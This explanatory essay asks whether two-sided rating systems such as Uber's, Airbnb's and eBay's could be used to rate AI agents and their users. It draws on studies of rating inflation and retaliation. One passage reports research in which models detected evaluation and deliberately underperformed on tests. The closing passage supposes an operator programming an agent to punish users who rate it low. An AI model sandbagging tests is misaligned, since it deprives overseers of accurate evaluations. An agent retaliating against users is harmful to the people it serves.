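# Two-sided rating systems as a template for evaluating AI agents and their users

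## How two-sided ratings work, and the case for applying them to AI agents

In a two-sided rating system, both parties to a transaction rate each other, and the scores affect their later opportunities. The ride-hailing company Uber, the lodging site Airbnb and the freelance marketplace Upwork all use one. These platforms bring together strangers who may never meet again, and the scores give them some reason to trust each other. AI agents now book travel, write software and make purchases for people, and researchers have begun to design reputation systems for them. Users could rate the agents, and the agents could rate users in return. Whether this would help people oversee AI depends on how well ratings work between people and how much of the mechanism still works when one party is software.

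### From request to rating

Uber lets drivers set a minimum rider rating (Uber, 2025), so a passenger with a poor score has fewer available drivers. Drivers might switch the minimum on late at night and relax it during the day. Passengers see the driver's average rating before and during the trip.

When an Uber trip ends, the app invites the rider and driver to rate each other from one to five stars. Uber's *How star ratings work* explains that anyone who gives fewer than five may be asked why, cancelled trips are not rated, and nobody learns who gave which score. Both parties see only averages. According to Uber's *Rating FAQs*, a driver's average covers the last 500 ratings, and a rider's appears after five trips. The FAQs also explain that five stars means the trip had no issues, while one star typically means a serious problem. An ordinary ride therefore gets five stars, which leaves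 no higher score for an excellent one.

In an average over 500 ratings, a single one-star rating lowers a driver's perfect score by less than a hundredth of a star. But the range of acceptable averages is also narrow. Uber's *Driver Access to the Platform* (2023) put the minimum for Minneapolis–St Paul at 4.5, the lowest minimum in the country at the time. A driver averages exactly 4.5 if half of passengers give four stars and half give five.

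Uber responds to low driver ratings in steps. After a passenger gives a driver one star, the company tries not to match them again, according to Uber's *Receipts and Driver Ratings*. Under the 2023 procedure, Uber warned drivers by email and text message when their average neared the city minimum. It suspended those who fell below the minimum until they completed a course. Drivers who returned and were still below the minimum after several more trips lost access permanently. Newer rules add some protection. In *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026), Uber describes cases in which a driver loses only certain types of trip, and promises that a person will evaluate every appeal. Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2025) gives drivers in that state 30 days to appeal and normally commits the company to answering within 14.

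When Uber calculates a driver's average, it also leaves out low ratings that passengers give because of traffic or price, and it may leave out those from people who habitually rate low. The average that can end a driver's work therefore depends on both passengers' ratings and Uber's decisions about which ones to count.

Passengers came under a similar rule later. Parker (2019), in *Safety and respect for all*, announced for Uber that riders with a "significantly below average rating" could lose access after receiving advice and several chances to improve. Fortune (2019) reported that the company would not publish the minimum rating, and that removed riders would also lose access to food delivery and Uber's other apps. Drivers still risk more than passengers because they can lose an income rather than a convenience.

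On Airbnb, guests and hosts write reviews as well as giving stars, and neither can read the other's review until both have submitted one or a deadline has passed. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports participation rates of 69% for guests and 79% for hosts.

### Information and sanction

A viewer's rating doesn't change a film, but people react to their scores with gratitude or offence, and the rater knows it. In *Lake Wobegon and the Panopticon*, Slee takes this as the main difference between rating products and rating people. Rating a driver therefore both describes the driver and affects them.

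A rating therefore informs strangers about past conduct, so that they can choose whom to deal with. It can also act as a sanction, since a bad rating can lead to lost business or removal from a platform. The prospect of this may change how people behave. Uber (2018) gave both reasons for its system, saying that riders and drivers answer for their behaviour and that each has a better idea of whom they are riding with. Holtz and Fradkin add that the platform also uses the scores to help struggling participants and remove bad actors.

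Ratings can influence how providers behave without giving customers useful information. Slee noticed that nearly all ratings on such platforms are excellent, which makes them uninformative, yet service providers live in fear of a bad one. He wrote a simulation to see whether both could be true at once. Each provider has a fixed level of competence. Provider and customer also go through a series of social exchanges in which each chooses to give or to take. Both do better if both give than if both take, but each does best by taking while the other gives. Some customers treat the dealing as a relationship, leaving a good rating after a good experience and no rating after a bad one. Others always take and rate bluntly. In Slee's runs, the scores fail to separate competent providers from incompetent ones, but they do reward providers who put up with anything.

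Slee assumed in the model that polite customers stay silent, so it cannot show how common such silence is. It does show that a score can be nearly useless for choosing a provider and still govern how providers behave. A score can also inform choices without governing what is rated. A film's rating, for example, informs viewers but has no effect on the film, though it may cost the studio money. Much of the argument depends on whether an AI agent is more like the driver or the film in this respect.

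### What there is to rate

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as buying things, writing code or sending messages. The operator is the person or company that deploys the agent and can change or withdraw it. The user gives the agent its task. If a shop runs an agent that handles refunds, the shop is the operator and a customer who wants a refund is the user. How the agent treats that customer depends on its configuration, meaning its model, instructions, tools and memory. The shop can replace any of these overnight and keep the agent's name, so it is unclear what a score under that name would describe.

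Ride-hailing already offers a partial example. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber may send a driverless Waymo car instead of a human driver. Uber's *Your autonomous ride is arriving now* says that passengers will be prompted to rate the ride, as they would with a driver. There is no driver to rate the passenger, but Waymo can use cameras in the car to check that it is clean and that people follow the in-car rules. This monitoring serves at least some of the purposes that drivers' ratings of passengers used to serve.

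### The case for the transfer

An agent's reputation now rests mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and on word of mouth. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) describes this and predicts that performance on actual jobs will come to count for more. This shift would be desirable because, across millions of real tasks, users bring agents problems that no test designer thought of, with messy files and incomplete instructions, and they see the results.

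Ratings from real use also avoid a weakness of testing. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, cites experiments in which advanced models detected that they were being evaluated, and others in which models deliberately underperformed on tests. A customer who asks an agent for a refund can report how it behaved in real use rather than in a test, though she sees only a small part of what it did.

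Ratings also spread the work of supervising agents among everyone who gives them tasks. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of span of control from the study of organisations: a manager can supervise only so many workers, and a human expert can watch only so many agents before fatigue sets in. Each rating takes a few seconds, and new ones keep arriving for as long as the agent is in service, after pre-release testing has ended. If the ratings are any good, they also reduce the total work, because an agent with a sound record needs less checking.

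The case for rating users starts with the harmful requests that agents receive. Someone who wants help with a fraud may try one agent after another until one complies, and unless operators share what they know, none of them learns of the others' refusals. A user score (a stored judgment about a user that affects how AI agents or platforms treat that user later) would pass the warning from one agent to the next. It might also protect the agents' own scores. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a trustworthy agent could faithfully carry out malicious instructions and damage its own reputation by doing so. They want audits that can distinguish a failing agent from a malicious user.

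This last point is a strong argument for keeping evidence about users, but a weaker one for giving them star ratings. Many such disputes could be settled with a log of the instructions, which is an outcome record, meaning evidence of what happened in a task rather than an opinion of it. Uber already allows something similar in some places, where drivers can record a trip and submit the recording to rebut a passenger's complaint.

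### What researchers have proposed so far

Two 2025 papers by Google DeepMind researchers propose ways to track the reputation of AI agents, but not of the people who use them. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials. For example, a marketplace might sign a statement that a selling agent has completed its transactions. The seller could show this to a buyer, who would check the signature and believe the statement only if the marketplace seemed trustworthy. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) adds penalties. Every agent would have a cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner, and the market would quickly block agents that breach trust. Before taking on high-consequence work, an agent would also deposit a stake,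 which is money it would lose if misconduct were proven.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* treats reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history and trust as a private threshold that whoever delegates the work sets for each task. Agents with little reputation would work under spending caps and mandatory oversight, and those with more would have greater freedom. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could cheat by accepting only easy jobs to build up its record. To limit fraud and malicious use, they say users should be able to check an agent's reputation while maintaining "their own reputational standing". They do not specify who would score the users, on what scale, or what a low score would lead to.

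Work from 2026 adds detail on how such systems could work, mostly for rating agents rather than users. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) presents Cairn, a service in which an agent checks a shared log before using a data source, tool or other agent, and adds a rating afterwards. Cairn does not include ratings of human users. *AgentReputation* (2026) is a framework for agents that write and review software, and it ties their reputation to verified work in a particular context. *Anduin* (2026) derives ratings from payments that buyers have already settled instead of from submitted opinions. Some of this infrastructure is in use. ERC-8004, a set of public registries on the Ethereum blockchain where agents can leave feedback on one another, has been live since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026).

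Several of these designs already depart from the ride-hailing model. The rater is often another agent, and signed credentials, verified work or payments replace personal impressions. For now, a system in which human users and AI agents rate each other, with consequences for both, remains largely an analogy with Uber and Airbnb.

### Seven premises

An analogy can still be a good guide if what makes ratings work between people also holds for agents and their users. The argument for applying two-sided ratings to AI agents needs seven premises.

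1. Ratings are informative and honest. Better service has to earn a higher score, and raters have to report what they experienced, even when a kinder answer would be more polite or a softer one safer. This is already in doubt on human platforms, before any AI comes into it.

2. Ratings are fair. Two parties who behave in the same way should receive the same score, whatever their race, sex or accent. A platform that removes people for low scores turns its raters' prejudices into its own decisions.

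3. The score follows the same party over time. Uber works hard at this: it compares drivers' faces with their profile photos and forbids duplicate accounts. An agent has no face, and its configuration can change while its name stays put. If the record and the party come apart, a score neither informs the next user nor deters anyone.

4. A bad score costs that party something. Drivers care about their average because they need the work. With an agent, the cost might have to fall on the operator to have any effect. Should this premise alone fail, ratings could still help users to choose, but they would lose their disciplining force.

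5. The raters are real. On Uber a rating comes from someone who took the trip. Where new identities cost next to nothing, one actor can create hundreds and have them praise one another, which is a form of Sybil attack: the use of many false identities by one actor to manipulate a system.

6. The raters can judge what matters. Passengers know whether the car was clean and whether the driver frightened them. Someone who asks an agent for a working program can see that it runs, and may have no idea that it leaves a customer database open to the internet.

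7. An AI's ratings of people are accurate enough, and lawful, to act on. A driver who marks a passenger down contributes one voice to an average of many drivers' opinions. A single model could judge millions of users, repeating the same mistake each time, and in many places the law restricts automated decisions about people. A scheme in which users rate agents and nobody rates users could do without this premise, though it would no longer be two-sided.

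## Why nearly everyone gets the top score

The median seller on eBay has 100% positive ratings, and a seller at the 10th percentile still has 98.21%, according to a study by Nosko and Tadelis (2015) cited in *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020). Buyers are less satisfied than these scores suggest. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2018) notes from the same study that more purchases end in a dispute than in negative feedback.

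Uber's passengers are about as generous. *Service Quality in the Gig Economy* (Athey, Castillo and Chandar, 2019) analysed millions of Chicago trips from early 2017 on UberX, the company's main service. Filippas and colleagues put the share with five stars at nearly 90%. This must be a share of rated trips, because passengers rated only 29.8% of all trips. They rated around 60% under an earlier design, when the app showed a rating screen after every trip.

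Such scores still contain some information, mostly at the bottom of the scale, even if five stars can't separate an adequate ride from an excellent one. Athey's team used sensor data from drivers' phones and found that passengers gave higher ratings when the driver braked gently and left the phone alone. Savchuk (2025) reports in *How Uber Steers Its Drivers Toward Better Performance* that, in a later version of the research, the drivers Uber had removed for low ratings drove significantly worse than average.

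### Better work or softer marking

Scores near the maximum might just mean that nearly everyone does good work, so Filippas and colleagues looked at how scores changed over time. They used almost a decade of records from a large online labour market, which Garg and Johari identify as oDesk, the forerunner of Upwork. Employers there hire people for remote jobs such as programming and graphic design, and rate them from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and about half a star of that rise came in 2007 alone. The share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in all four other marketplaces for which the researchers could get data, including a home-sharing site.

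Some of the rise could be real improvement, since workers gain experience and platforms get better at matching them to jobs. The rest is rating inflation. To separate the two, Filippas and colleagues used employers' written comments, a measure of satisfaction that employers had less reason to exaggerate. They trained a model on 1,492 early reviews to predict the number of stars from the words, then applied it to later reviews. By the early standard, the comments from early 2016 would have earned an average of 4.25 stars, but employers gave 4.86. The average had started at 3.96, so roughly 0.6 of the 0.9-star rise, or 68%, was inflation.

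The share of the rise attributed to lower standards depends on the method. A larger training sample from later years gave 57%, and an earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), put it at 35–45% or more. In the 2022 journal version, Filippas and colleagues say only that inflation accounts for "much of" the increase. Written praise inflates too (one employer called a job "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development"), so all of these estimates may be too low.

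A simpler check, which needs no model, is to compare ratings from employers who described the work as "terrible". They gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Changes in the mix of people or jobs don't account for the rise, since ratings went up among both first-time and experienced employers, and for both cheap and expensive jobs.

The scores seem to have become less useful for telling good workers from bad. In 2007, differences between workers explained about 68% of the variation in scores. By 2016 they explained about 30%, and the rest was noise. This calculation assumes that workers' abilities were as widely spread in 2016 as in 2007, which is hard to check. But the drop is large, and we would expect it when 85% of jobs get the same score.

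### What employers said in private

The platform also ran an experiment that showed how much criticism employers were leaving out of their public ratings. Alongside the public rating, it began asking employers whether they would hire the worker again, and told them that only the platform would see the answer. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% gave a public score of three stars or less in the same period. Of the employers who would definitely not rehire the worker, 28% publicly gave more than four stars. Hardly anyone praised a worker in private while criticising them in public.

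In June 2014 the platform replaced the private question with a scale from 0 to 10. Over the following months the average private score fell while the average public score rose, even though the same employers were rating the same jobs.

Then, in March 2015, the platform began showing each worker's average private score to future employers. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so workers could not tell who had given which score. An employer who feared only an angry reply therefore had little reason to score differently. Yet private scores began to rise at once, while the tone of the written comments barely changed. The gap between the scores and what the comments would have predicted widened by only about 0.13 points on the ten-point scale, but it continued to grow from month to month.

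Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers did not want to damage a worker's prospects. They concede that workers may also have started telling employers how much the private score now mattered, or offering to fix poor work in return for a better score. Under either explanation, employers were frank when their answers had no consequences and became less frank once those answers could lose a worker future jobs. Fear of a bad rating in return cannot explain the change, because the platform revealed both sides' public ratings together, as Airbnb does.

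### How the norm climbs

Filippas and colleagues express the employer's choice as a simple inequality. After a bad job, an honest rating gives the employer some satisfaction, *b*. It also costs the worker an amount Δ*w* in future pay, and the employer feels a fraction *c* of that loss, through guilt or through having to deal with complaints. The employer gives a good rating anyway if

*b* ≤ *c* × Δ*w*.

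Their model has only two ratings, good and bad, and pay depends on how likely a worker is to succeed next time. Suppose, as they do in a simulation, that half the workers succeed at 80% of jobs and the other half at 20%. If all employers are honest, a worker with a good rating has a 68% chance of succeeding at the next job and one with a bad rating has a 32% chance, so a bad rating costs the worker 36% of the value of a successful job. If nearly all employers give good ratings whatever happens, a good rating carries almost no information, the 68% falls towards 50%, and the cost of a bad rating falls towards 18%. Each employer therefore has a little less reason to lie as fewer employers are honest, so inflation slows and eventually stops. The curve on the real platform was similar, steep in 2007 and much flatter later.

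On a five-star scale, the meaning of the middle scores can also change, which a model with two ratings leaves out. When scores are spread widely, four stars is a respectable result. Once most workers have five, employers start to read four as a warning, so it harms the worker more and the next employer is more reluctant to give it. Filippas and colleagues argue that this is why scores keep rising. Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars* describes a driver for Lyft, Uber's main American rival, who posted a guide to the star ratings in his car. It defined four stars as "This driver sucks, fire him slowly".

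On eBay, where bad ratings are rare, a single one can do a lot of damage. Garg and Johari cite research in which a seller's weekly sales typically grew by 5% before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% afterwards. There is also weak evidence in the Chicago data that passengers hold back low ratings that could harm a driver. Passengers could use the Uber app to book licensed taxis, whose drivers Uber did not remove for low ratings, and they gave four stars to a larger share of those trips. They may have felt freer to do so, though the taxi rides may just have been worse.

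### How many ratings it takes

If unhappy users don't leave ratings, it takes longer to find out which agents are good. Hui, Klein and Stahl note in *Learning from Online Ratings* (2024) that nobody has established how many transactions it takes for ratings to reveal a seller's quality. An invented example with two AI agents gives a rough idea of the number.

Suppose that one agent succeeds in 98% of its tasks and the other in 90%. A platform wants to tell them apart by the usual statistical standards, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference between two equally good agents and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The number of ratings it needs for each agent is roughly

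*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two agents' shares of good ratings. If users report every failure, these shares are 0.98 and 0.90, and *n* is about 134. The better agent would get about 3 bad ratings and the worse one about 13.

Now suppose that users report only one failure in five and give the other failures the top score. The agents' shares of good ratings become 99.6% and 98%, and the platform needs about 720 ratings of each agent to collect roughly the same number of bad ratings as before. If only 30% of users leave a rating, as on UberX, that takes 2,400 tasks per agent, compared with about 450 if those users reported every failure. An average over the last 500 ratings, like the one Uber uses for drivers, would cover too few ratings.

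A popular AI agent might complete 2,400 tasks in an afternoon, so this kind of silence is less of a problem for agents than for drivers. But the example assumes that users are equally forgiving of both agents. If they reported every failure of the better agent but only one in five of the worse one's, perhaps because the worse one apologises better, both would have 2% bad ratings, and collecting more ratings would not distinguish them.

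### Changing the question

Private feedback is one remedy for inflated ratings. On oDesk, it predicted workers' later ratings better than public feedback did, but this advantage shrank once private feedback affected workers' prospects. Private feedback may suit AI agents better than human workers, because the operator can use a complaint to fix the agent. It helps the next user less, because they have to choose an agent without seeing the complaint.

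Garg and Johari tested whether different wording would help. For 90 days in 2018, the same labour market added an optional private question to its feedback form and randomly varied the wording between clients. Some clients rated the freelancer from 0 to 5, and others chose from a scale of descriptions, such as one running from "Worst Freelancer I've Hired" to "Best Freelancer I've Hired". The descriptive scales had more positive options than negative ones, so a client could be kind without choosing the top answer.

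Raters gave the top score, a five, 80.6% of the time on the numbered scale and at most 35.8% of the time on any descriptive scale. Garg and Johari had expected this difference because people dislike feeling dishonest. Calling a mediocre freelancer the best you have ever hired feels like a lie, but giving them five stars hardly does, since everyone knows that five stars means acceptable.

The descriptions were also more informative. Clients who gave a five on the numbered scale were 1.18 times as likely as average to hire the freelancer again during the trial, compared with 1.56 times for those who chose "Best Freelancer I've Hired". Clients who gave less than a five almost never rehired the freelancer, so low ratings did indicate bad experiences. But as with Uber's drivers, the numbered scale was much worse at distinguishing good from excellent.

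Some clients saw a note saying that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score. Their average answer was 3.78, compared with 3.76 for clients who did not see the note. If clients inflated ratings mainly out of kindness, the note should have lowered the average. The descriptions may have already made it easy to be honest, since "Average" is not a harsh label. Or many clients may not have read the note. When the platform shuffled the order of the answers, clients tended to pick whichever came first, which suggests that some were not reading closely.

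The better scale may lose its advantage over time. Average answers did not visibly rise during the 90 days, but answers from clients who gave at least ten ratings rose slowly, at a rate that could add a full point after 100 ratings. Few clients hire 100 freelancers in a year, but someone who rates an AI agent on several tasks a day would reach 100 ratings within weeks. Comparative wording is also a weakness for AI because agents are improving quickly. An agent that was the best a user had tried in January could be below average by December without having changed.

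### When there is nobody to pity

If people inflate ratings to avoid hurting someone, we would expect them to be franker when rating things that can't be hurt. Filippas and colleagues note that ratings of products and films do have lower averages and a wider spread than ratings of people, and that in some cases they fall over time. Slee puts the most common Netflix film rating at around 3.5 out of five. An AI agent doesn't need income to live on, so users might judge it as freely as they judge a film.

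It would be a mistake to count on that, though. Some agents will belong to small businesses whose owners ask for five stars, and users may want to spare them a bad rating. Habit matters too. When oDesk introduced a new numbered scale in 2007, the average score began at about 3.8. When Garg and Johari's trial added one in 2018, scores were high from the start and averaged 4.59. By then, clients had learned that anything less than five was a complaint. People who have spent years giving drivers five stars will probably do the same for an AI agent if an app shows them the same scale.

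Uber could test this fairly directly by comparing ratings of its driverless Waymo rides with ratings of human drivers on similar trips, with some allowance for differences in driving. This would show how much of the generosity remains when a low rating can't hurt a driver.

Recent experiments have compared how people rate AI and human workers, but they mostly measure satisfaction with the service. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. About 60% of the recruiters surveyed beforehand expected the AI's interviews to be worse, according to the business school Chicago Booth. Applicants rated the two about equally. The satisfaction survey had around 2,700 responses, according to *Study Shows AI Agent Interviewers Improve Hiring Retention in Customer Service Jobs*.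 The applicants probably had little reason to think that a low score would get a recruiter fired, so the result shows that people can be as satisfied with an AI as with a person, but not whether they would rate the AI more frankly when the score has consequences.

Other work has found that people do treat AI differently from humans, in ways that depend on the situation. University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023) describes experiments in which a researcher named Castelo told some participants that their chatbot was a human. People were less satisfied when they believed they were dealing with a bot, even if it worked just as well. But a bot that was much faster than a human scored higher than the human. Holger Roschk of Aalborg University, who worked on a meta-analysis of such studies, suggests that a machine's insensitivity can even be disarming, for example when it turns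 down a loan application.

People may also apply social expectations to software. Trinity College Dublin describes an experiment by Cui and Yasseri (2026) in which a manager chose one member of a three-person team for a small bonus. Participants who missed out reacted more negatively when the manager was an AI presented as female, though the decision was the same.

A general prejudice against AI would do little harm on a platform where users choose only between AI agents, because it would lower every score by a similar amount. It would matter more on a freelance site that lists people and AI agents together. If clients give a struggling human five stars out of sympathy and an equally good agent an honest four, the site will rank the human higher.

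## How fear of retaliation distorts ratings

Retaliation means giving someone a bad rating because they gave you one. Employers on oDesk had no reason to fear it. But other platforms, including eBay and early Airbnb, published each rating as soon as it came in, so the second party could read a bad rating and retaliate. A dissatisfied customer who expects this may wait to leave a rating or never leave one.

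### A game with two moves

Suppose a buyer receives a camera with a scratched lens. He can leave a negative rating, and the seller can then leave one in return. Say the buyer gains 2 points from warning other buyers, whoever receives a negative rating loses 5 points, and the seller gains 1 point from retaliating.

| What happens | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer stays silent | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer complains, seller does nothing | 2 | −5 |
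| Buyer complains, seller retaliates | −3 | −4 |

If the buyer complains, the seller does better by retaliating. The buyer expects this, so he stays silent out of fear of retaliation, even though nobody retaliates in this game. A platform that counted retaliatory ratings would find none and might wrongly conclude that retaliation wasn't affecting its ratings.

The threat of retaliation works only if retaliating is worth something to the seller. Rating takes effort, and a calculating seller who will never meet the buyer again would not bother. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) suggests several reasons why eBay sellers retaliated anyway. Some were probably angry. Others may have wanted to deter future buyers from complaining, since those buyers could see how the seller had responded to earlier complaints. eBay also let two traders withdraw their ratings by agreement,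 so a seller who had retaliated could offer to withdraw that rating if the buyer did the same.

Real sellers retaliate only some of the time. If *q* is the probability of retaliation, *L* the loss it causes and *v* the value of reporting, the buyer reports a bad experience only if

*v* > *q* × *L*.

With the numbers above, the buyer reports if the chance of retaliation is below 40%. A platform can reduce *q* by hiding his rating until the seller can no longer respond to it, or reduce *L* by making sellers' ratings of buyers harmless. Buyers can also lower *q* by rating just before the deadline. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) cites earlier research that found negative ratings on eBay became much more likely towards the end of the rating period.

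### Retaliation on eBay

Bolton and colleagues analysed 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers could each rate the other positive, neutral or negative. About 70% of traders on each side left a rating. If buyers and sellers had decided independently, both would have rated in 49% of transactions, but both did in 64%. Sellers in particular liked to go second. They rated 87% of the buyers who had already rated them and 51% of those who had not.

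The order also affected the ratings themselves. On a scale from 0 (the two ratings are unrelated) to 1 (they always agree), agreement was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. Bad transactions that upset both parties would not explain this gap, because they would raise agreement whoever rated first. When both left a neutral or negative rating, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day of receiving one from the buyer, but about three days after receiving a positive one.

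Many unhappy buyers seem to have waited for the seller to rate them before complaining. In more than 70% of the transactions where the buyer complained and the seller left a positive rating, the seller had rated first.

When both parties left ratings, both complained less than 1.2% of the time. But Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of eBay transactions, while in one of their own samples American buyers left a critical rating only 1.4% of the time. The 21% estimate depends on assumptions about why people stay silent, and fear is only one possible reason. Even so, the gap is far too large to judge the problem by counting retaliatory ratings.

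Reciprocity also did some good. Sellers would offer a positive rating in exchange for one, which put successful sales on the record. A platform that stopped all reciprocity might lose those ratings along with the retaliatory ones.

### Testing two remedies

Bolton's team, which was advising eBay, compared two ways to protect unhappy buyers. One was simultaneous reveal, which keeps both ratings hidden until both are submitted or a deadline passes. The other kept eBay's open ratings but added a detailed rating that only buyers could give and that sellers would see only as an average.

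Other sites offered some evidence on simultaneous reveal. On MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian site, buyers left critical ratings 18.7% of the time, though Brazil's postal and payment services may have given them more to complain about. RentACoder, a marketplace for programming jobs, switched from open to hidden ratings in 2005. Agreement between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, while the average rating hardly changed. The fall in agreement suggests that people had stopped reciprocating the ratings they received.

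To see the effects on trade, the team ran an experiment in April 2007 with 192 students, who traded for 60 rounds in a simplified eBay. In each round, three buyers bid for an item worth between 100 and 300 points to each of them at full quality. The winner paid automatically, and the seller then chose a quality from 0 to 100%, with each percentage point costing the seller one point. If the buyer valued the item at 200 points, a seller who delivered 60% quality instead of 100% saved 40 points, and the buyer lost 80.

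Participants alternated between buying and selling, so a bad rating they received as buyers could hurt them later as sellers. Because payment was automatic, buyers had no way to misbehave, so sellers had no fair grounds for rating them negatively.

Some participants used open ratings, some rated simultaneously, and the rest used open ratings plus the extra buyers' rating. Simultaneous rating reduced agreement between the two sides from 0.68 to 0.41. Some agreement remained, presumably because sellers who had delivered poor quality could guess how the buyer would rate them. Participation also fell, from 80% to 68% among buyers and from about 60% to 34% among sellers. The extra buyers' rating had no significant effect on participation.

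Under both remedies, buyers rated mediocre goods more harshly, and scores became more informative. A seller with a net score of 10 (positive ratings minus negative ones) had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality under open ratings and about an 80% chance under either remedy.

The benefits for trade were less certain. With open ratings, the market achieved 47% of the possible gains from trade. Adding the extra buyers' rating increased these gains by 27%, which was statistically significant. Simultaneous reveal increased them by 16%, which was not. Each version had only eight independent groups of traders, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from hiding ratings.

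eBay chose the extra rating and introduced it in spring 2007. Buyers could now give one to five stars for things like the item's description and the speed of shipping, and sellers saw only averages, once they had at least ten ratings. Some buyers used the new form to say what they would not say openly. About 15% of those who gave the lowest detailed ratings still left a positive public one. Sellers retaliated against 0.4% of these buyers, compared with 46.8% of those who also complained in public.

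In the invented game, the buyer complains openly if the chance of retaliation is below 40%, so this difference would change his decision. The true risk of retaliation for complaining openly may have been higher than 46.8%, because buyers who thought retaliation especially likely probably didn't complain.

### eBay's 2008 rule change

In January 2008 eBay announced that buyers were "more afraid than ever to leave honest, accurate feedback". In its data, sellers retaliated eight times as often as buyers did. eBay dealt with retaliation by giving up half of its two-sided system. From May, sellers could leave a buyer only a positive rating or none at all.

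Klein and colleagues followed about 15,000 eBay users from 2006 to 2009 to see how sellers responded to the new rule. They measured sellers' behaviour with the detailed ratings, which the rule left alone and which buyers could already give without fear of retaliation. The average rose by 0.058 stars from 4.71, which closed about a fifth of the gap between the average seller and a perfect score of five.

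Ratings rose by 0.090 stars for sellers who had been below the median and by 0.032 for the others. Some of the weaker sellers' gain could be regression to the mean, but that should have lowered the stronger sellers' ratings, which also rose. The rule may also have encouraged previously silent buyers to leave ratings, but any who were unhappy would have lowered the average.

There was no comparison group of sellers under the old rule, so rating inflation could also explain the rise. But the detailed ratings showed almost no upward trend before May 2008 and began to climb immediately afterwards, which is evidence against inflation.

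Klein and colleagues found no increase in the number of sellers leaving eBay and concluded that sellers improved because buyers could now complain openly. In *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan also found that quality improved after the rule change, but they attributed 49–77% of the improvement to weak sellers leaving or losing market share. The findings are partly compatible, because a seller who loses half her sales but stays on eBay has lost market share in the second study without counting as an exit in the first. The studies still disagree about how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from buyers switching sellers.

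### Simultaneous reveal on Airbnb

Airbnb continued to let guests and hosts rate each other but changed when they could see the ratings. Before July 2014, it published each review immediately and accepted reviews for 30 days after checkout, according to *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021). Since then, it has shown both reviews at the same time and accepted them for only 14 days.

Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, analysed the experiment Airbnb ran before the switch. The experiment began on 8 May 2014, and the sample covers stays that ended by 12 June. Some reviews appeared immediately, as before, and others stayed hidden under the new rule.

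Hiding reviews increased participation, contrary to what happened in the laboratory. Holtz and Fradkin report that guests wrote 2% more reviews and hosts 10% more. The time between the first review and the second also fell by 35%, according to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*. Fradkin and colleagues think people were curious. A host who knows that a guest has written a review can read it at once by writing her own. In the laboratory, rating someone didn't unlock anything, which may explain the difference.

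Reviews also became slightly more critical. The share of guests' ratings that were five stars fell from 74% to 73%, and the share of their reviews with negative text rose from 13% to 14%. But one-star ratings from guests fell by 31%, which suggests that many of them had been replies to a host's criticism. The average rating guests gave fell by only 0.25%, about a hundredth of a star.

These changes are modest, and Airbnb's ratings remained very high, so fear of retaliation was evidently a small part of why they were high. Simultaneous reveal does not stop guests from inflating a rating out of kindness or because they have met the host.

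Fradkin and colleagues found no evidence that the new system made it easier for guests to avoid poor listings. Fradkin says in Platform Papers' *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* that even large samples showed no effect on market outcomes. Among 115,157 guests, those in the new system booked about 1% fewer nights by the end of the year, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This experiment could not easily have detected a lasting benefit. Airbnb moved everyone to the new system in July, so by the end of the year the two groups differed only in the rules they had been under for a couple of months in spring. A change of one percentage point in five-star ratings over such a short time would hardly alter a listing's reputation. The result is good evidence against a large, quick benefit but only weak evidence against a slow one.

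### An argument for rating in both directions

Dropping one side's ratings may be the surest way to stop retaliation, so a platform needs a good reason to keep them. *You Get What You Give* (Proserpio, Xu and Zervas, 2018) offers one. The paper defines reciprocity as matching another person's effort rather than trading ratings, as when a guest keeps the flat tidy and the host goes out of her way to help. In its model, effort by either party makes the other's effort more worthwhile. Rating guests strengthens this effect, because a guest who cares about his score tries harder for a host who will notice.

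In the Airbnb data, frequent hosts get lower ratings than occasional hosts and also seem to reciprocate less. Proserpio and colleagues could not observe reciprocity directly. Their main proxy is the length of hosts' reviews of guests, which also depends on how busy a host is. Frequent hosts may have less time for each guest, regardless of how willing they are to reciprocate.

An operator whose agent serves a million users resembles the frequent host more than the occasional one. Users' effort still matters, since an agent can do better work with clear instructions and tidy files. But users already have a reason to help, because they receive the work. Rating them would add an incentive mainly where their careless or abusive behaviour harms someone else.

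### When the other party is an AI agent

An AI agent need not retaliate out of anger, but its operator may still want to discourage bad ratings. The operator could program the agent to give a low user score to anyone who rates it below four stars, or to put that person's next task at the back of the queue.

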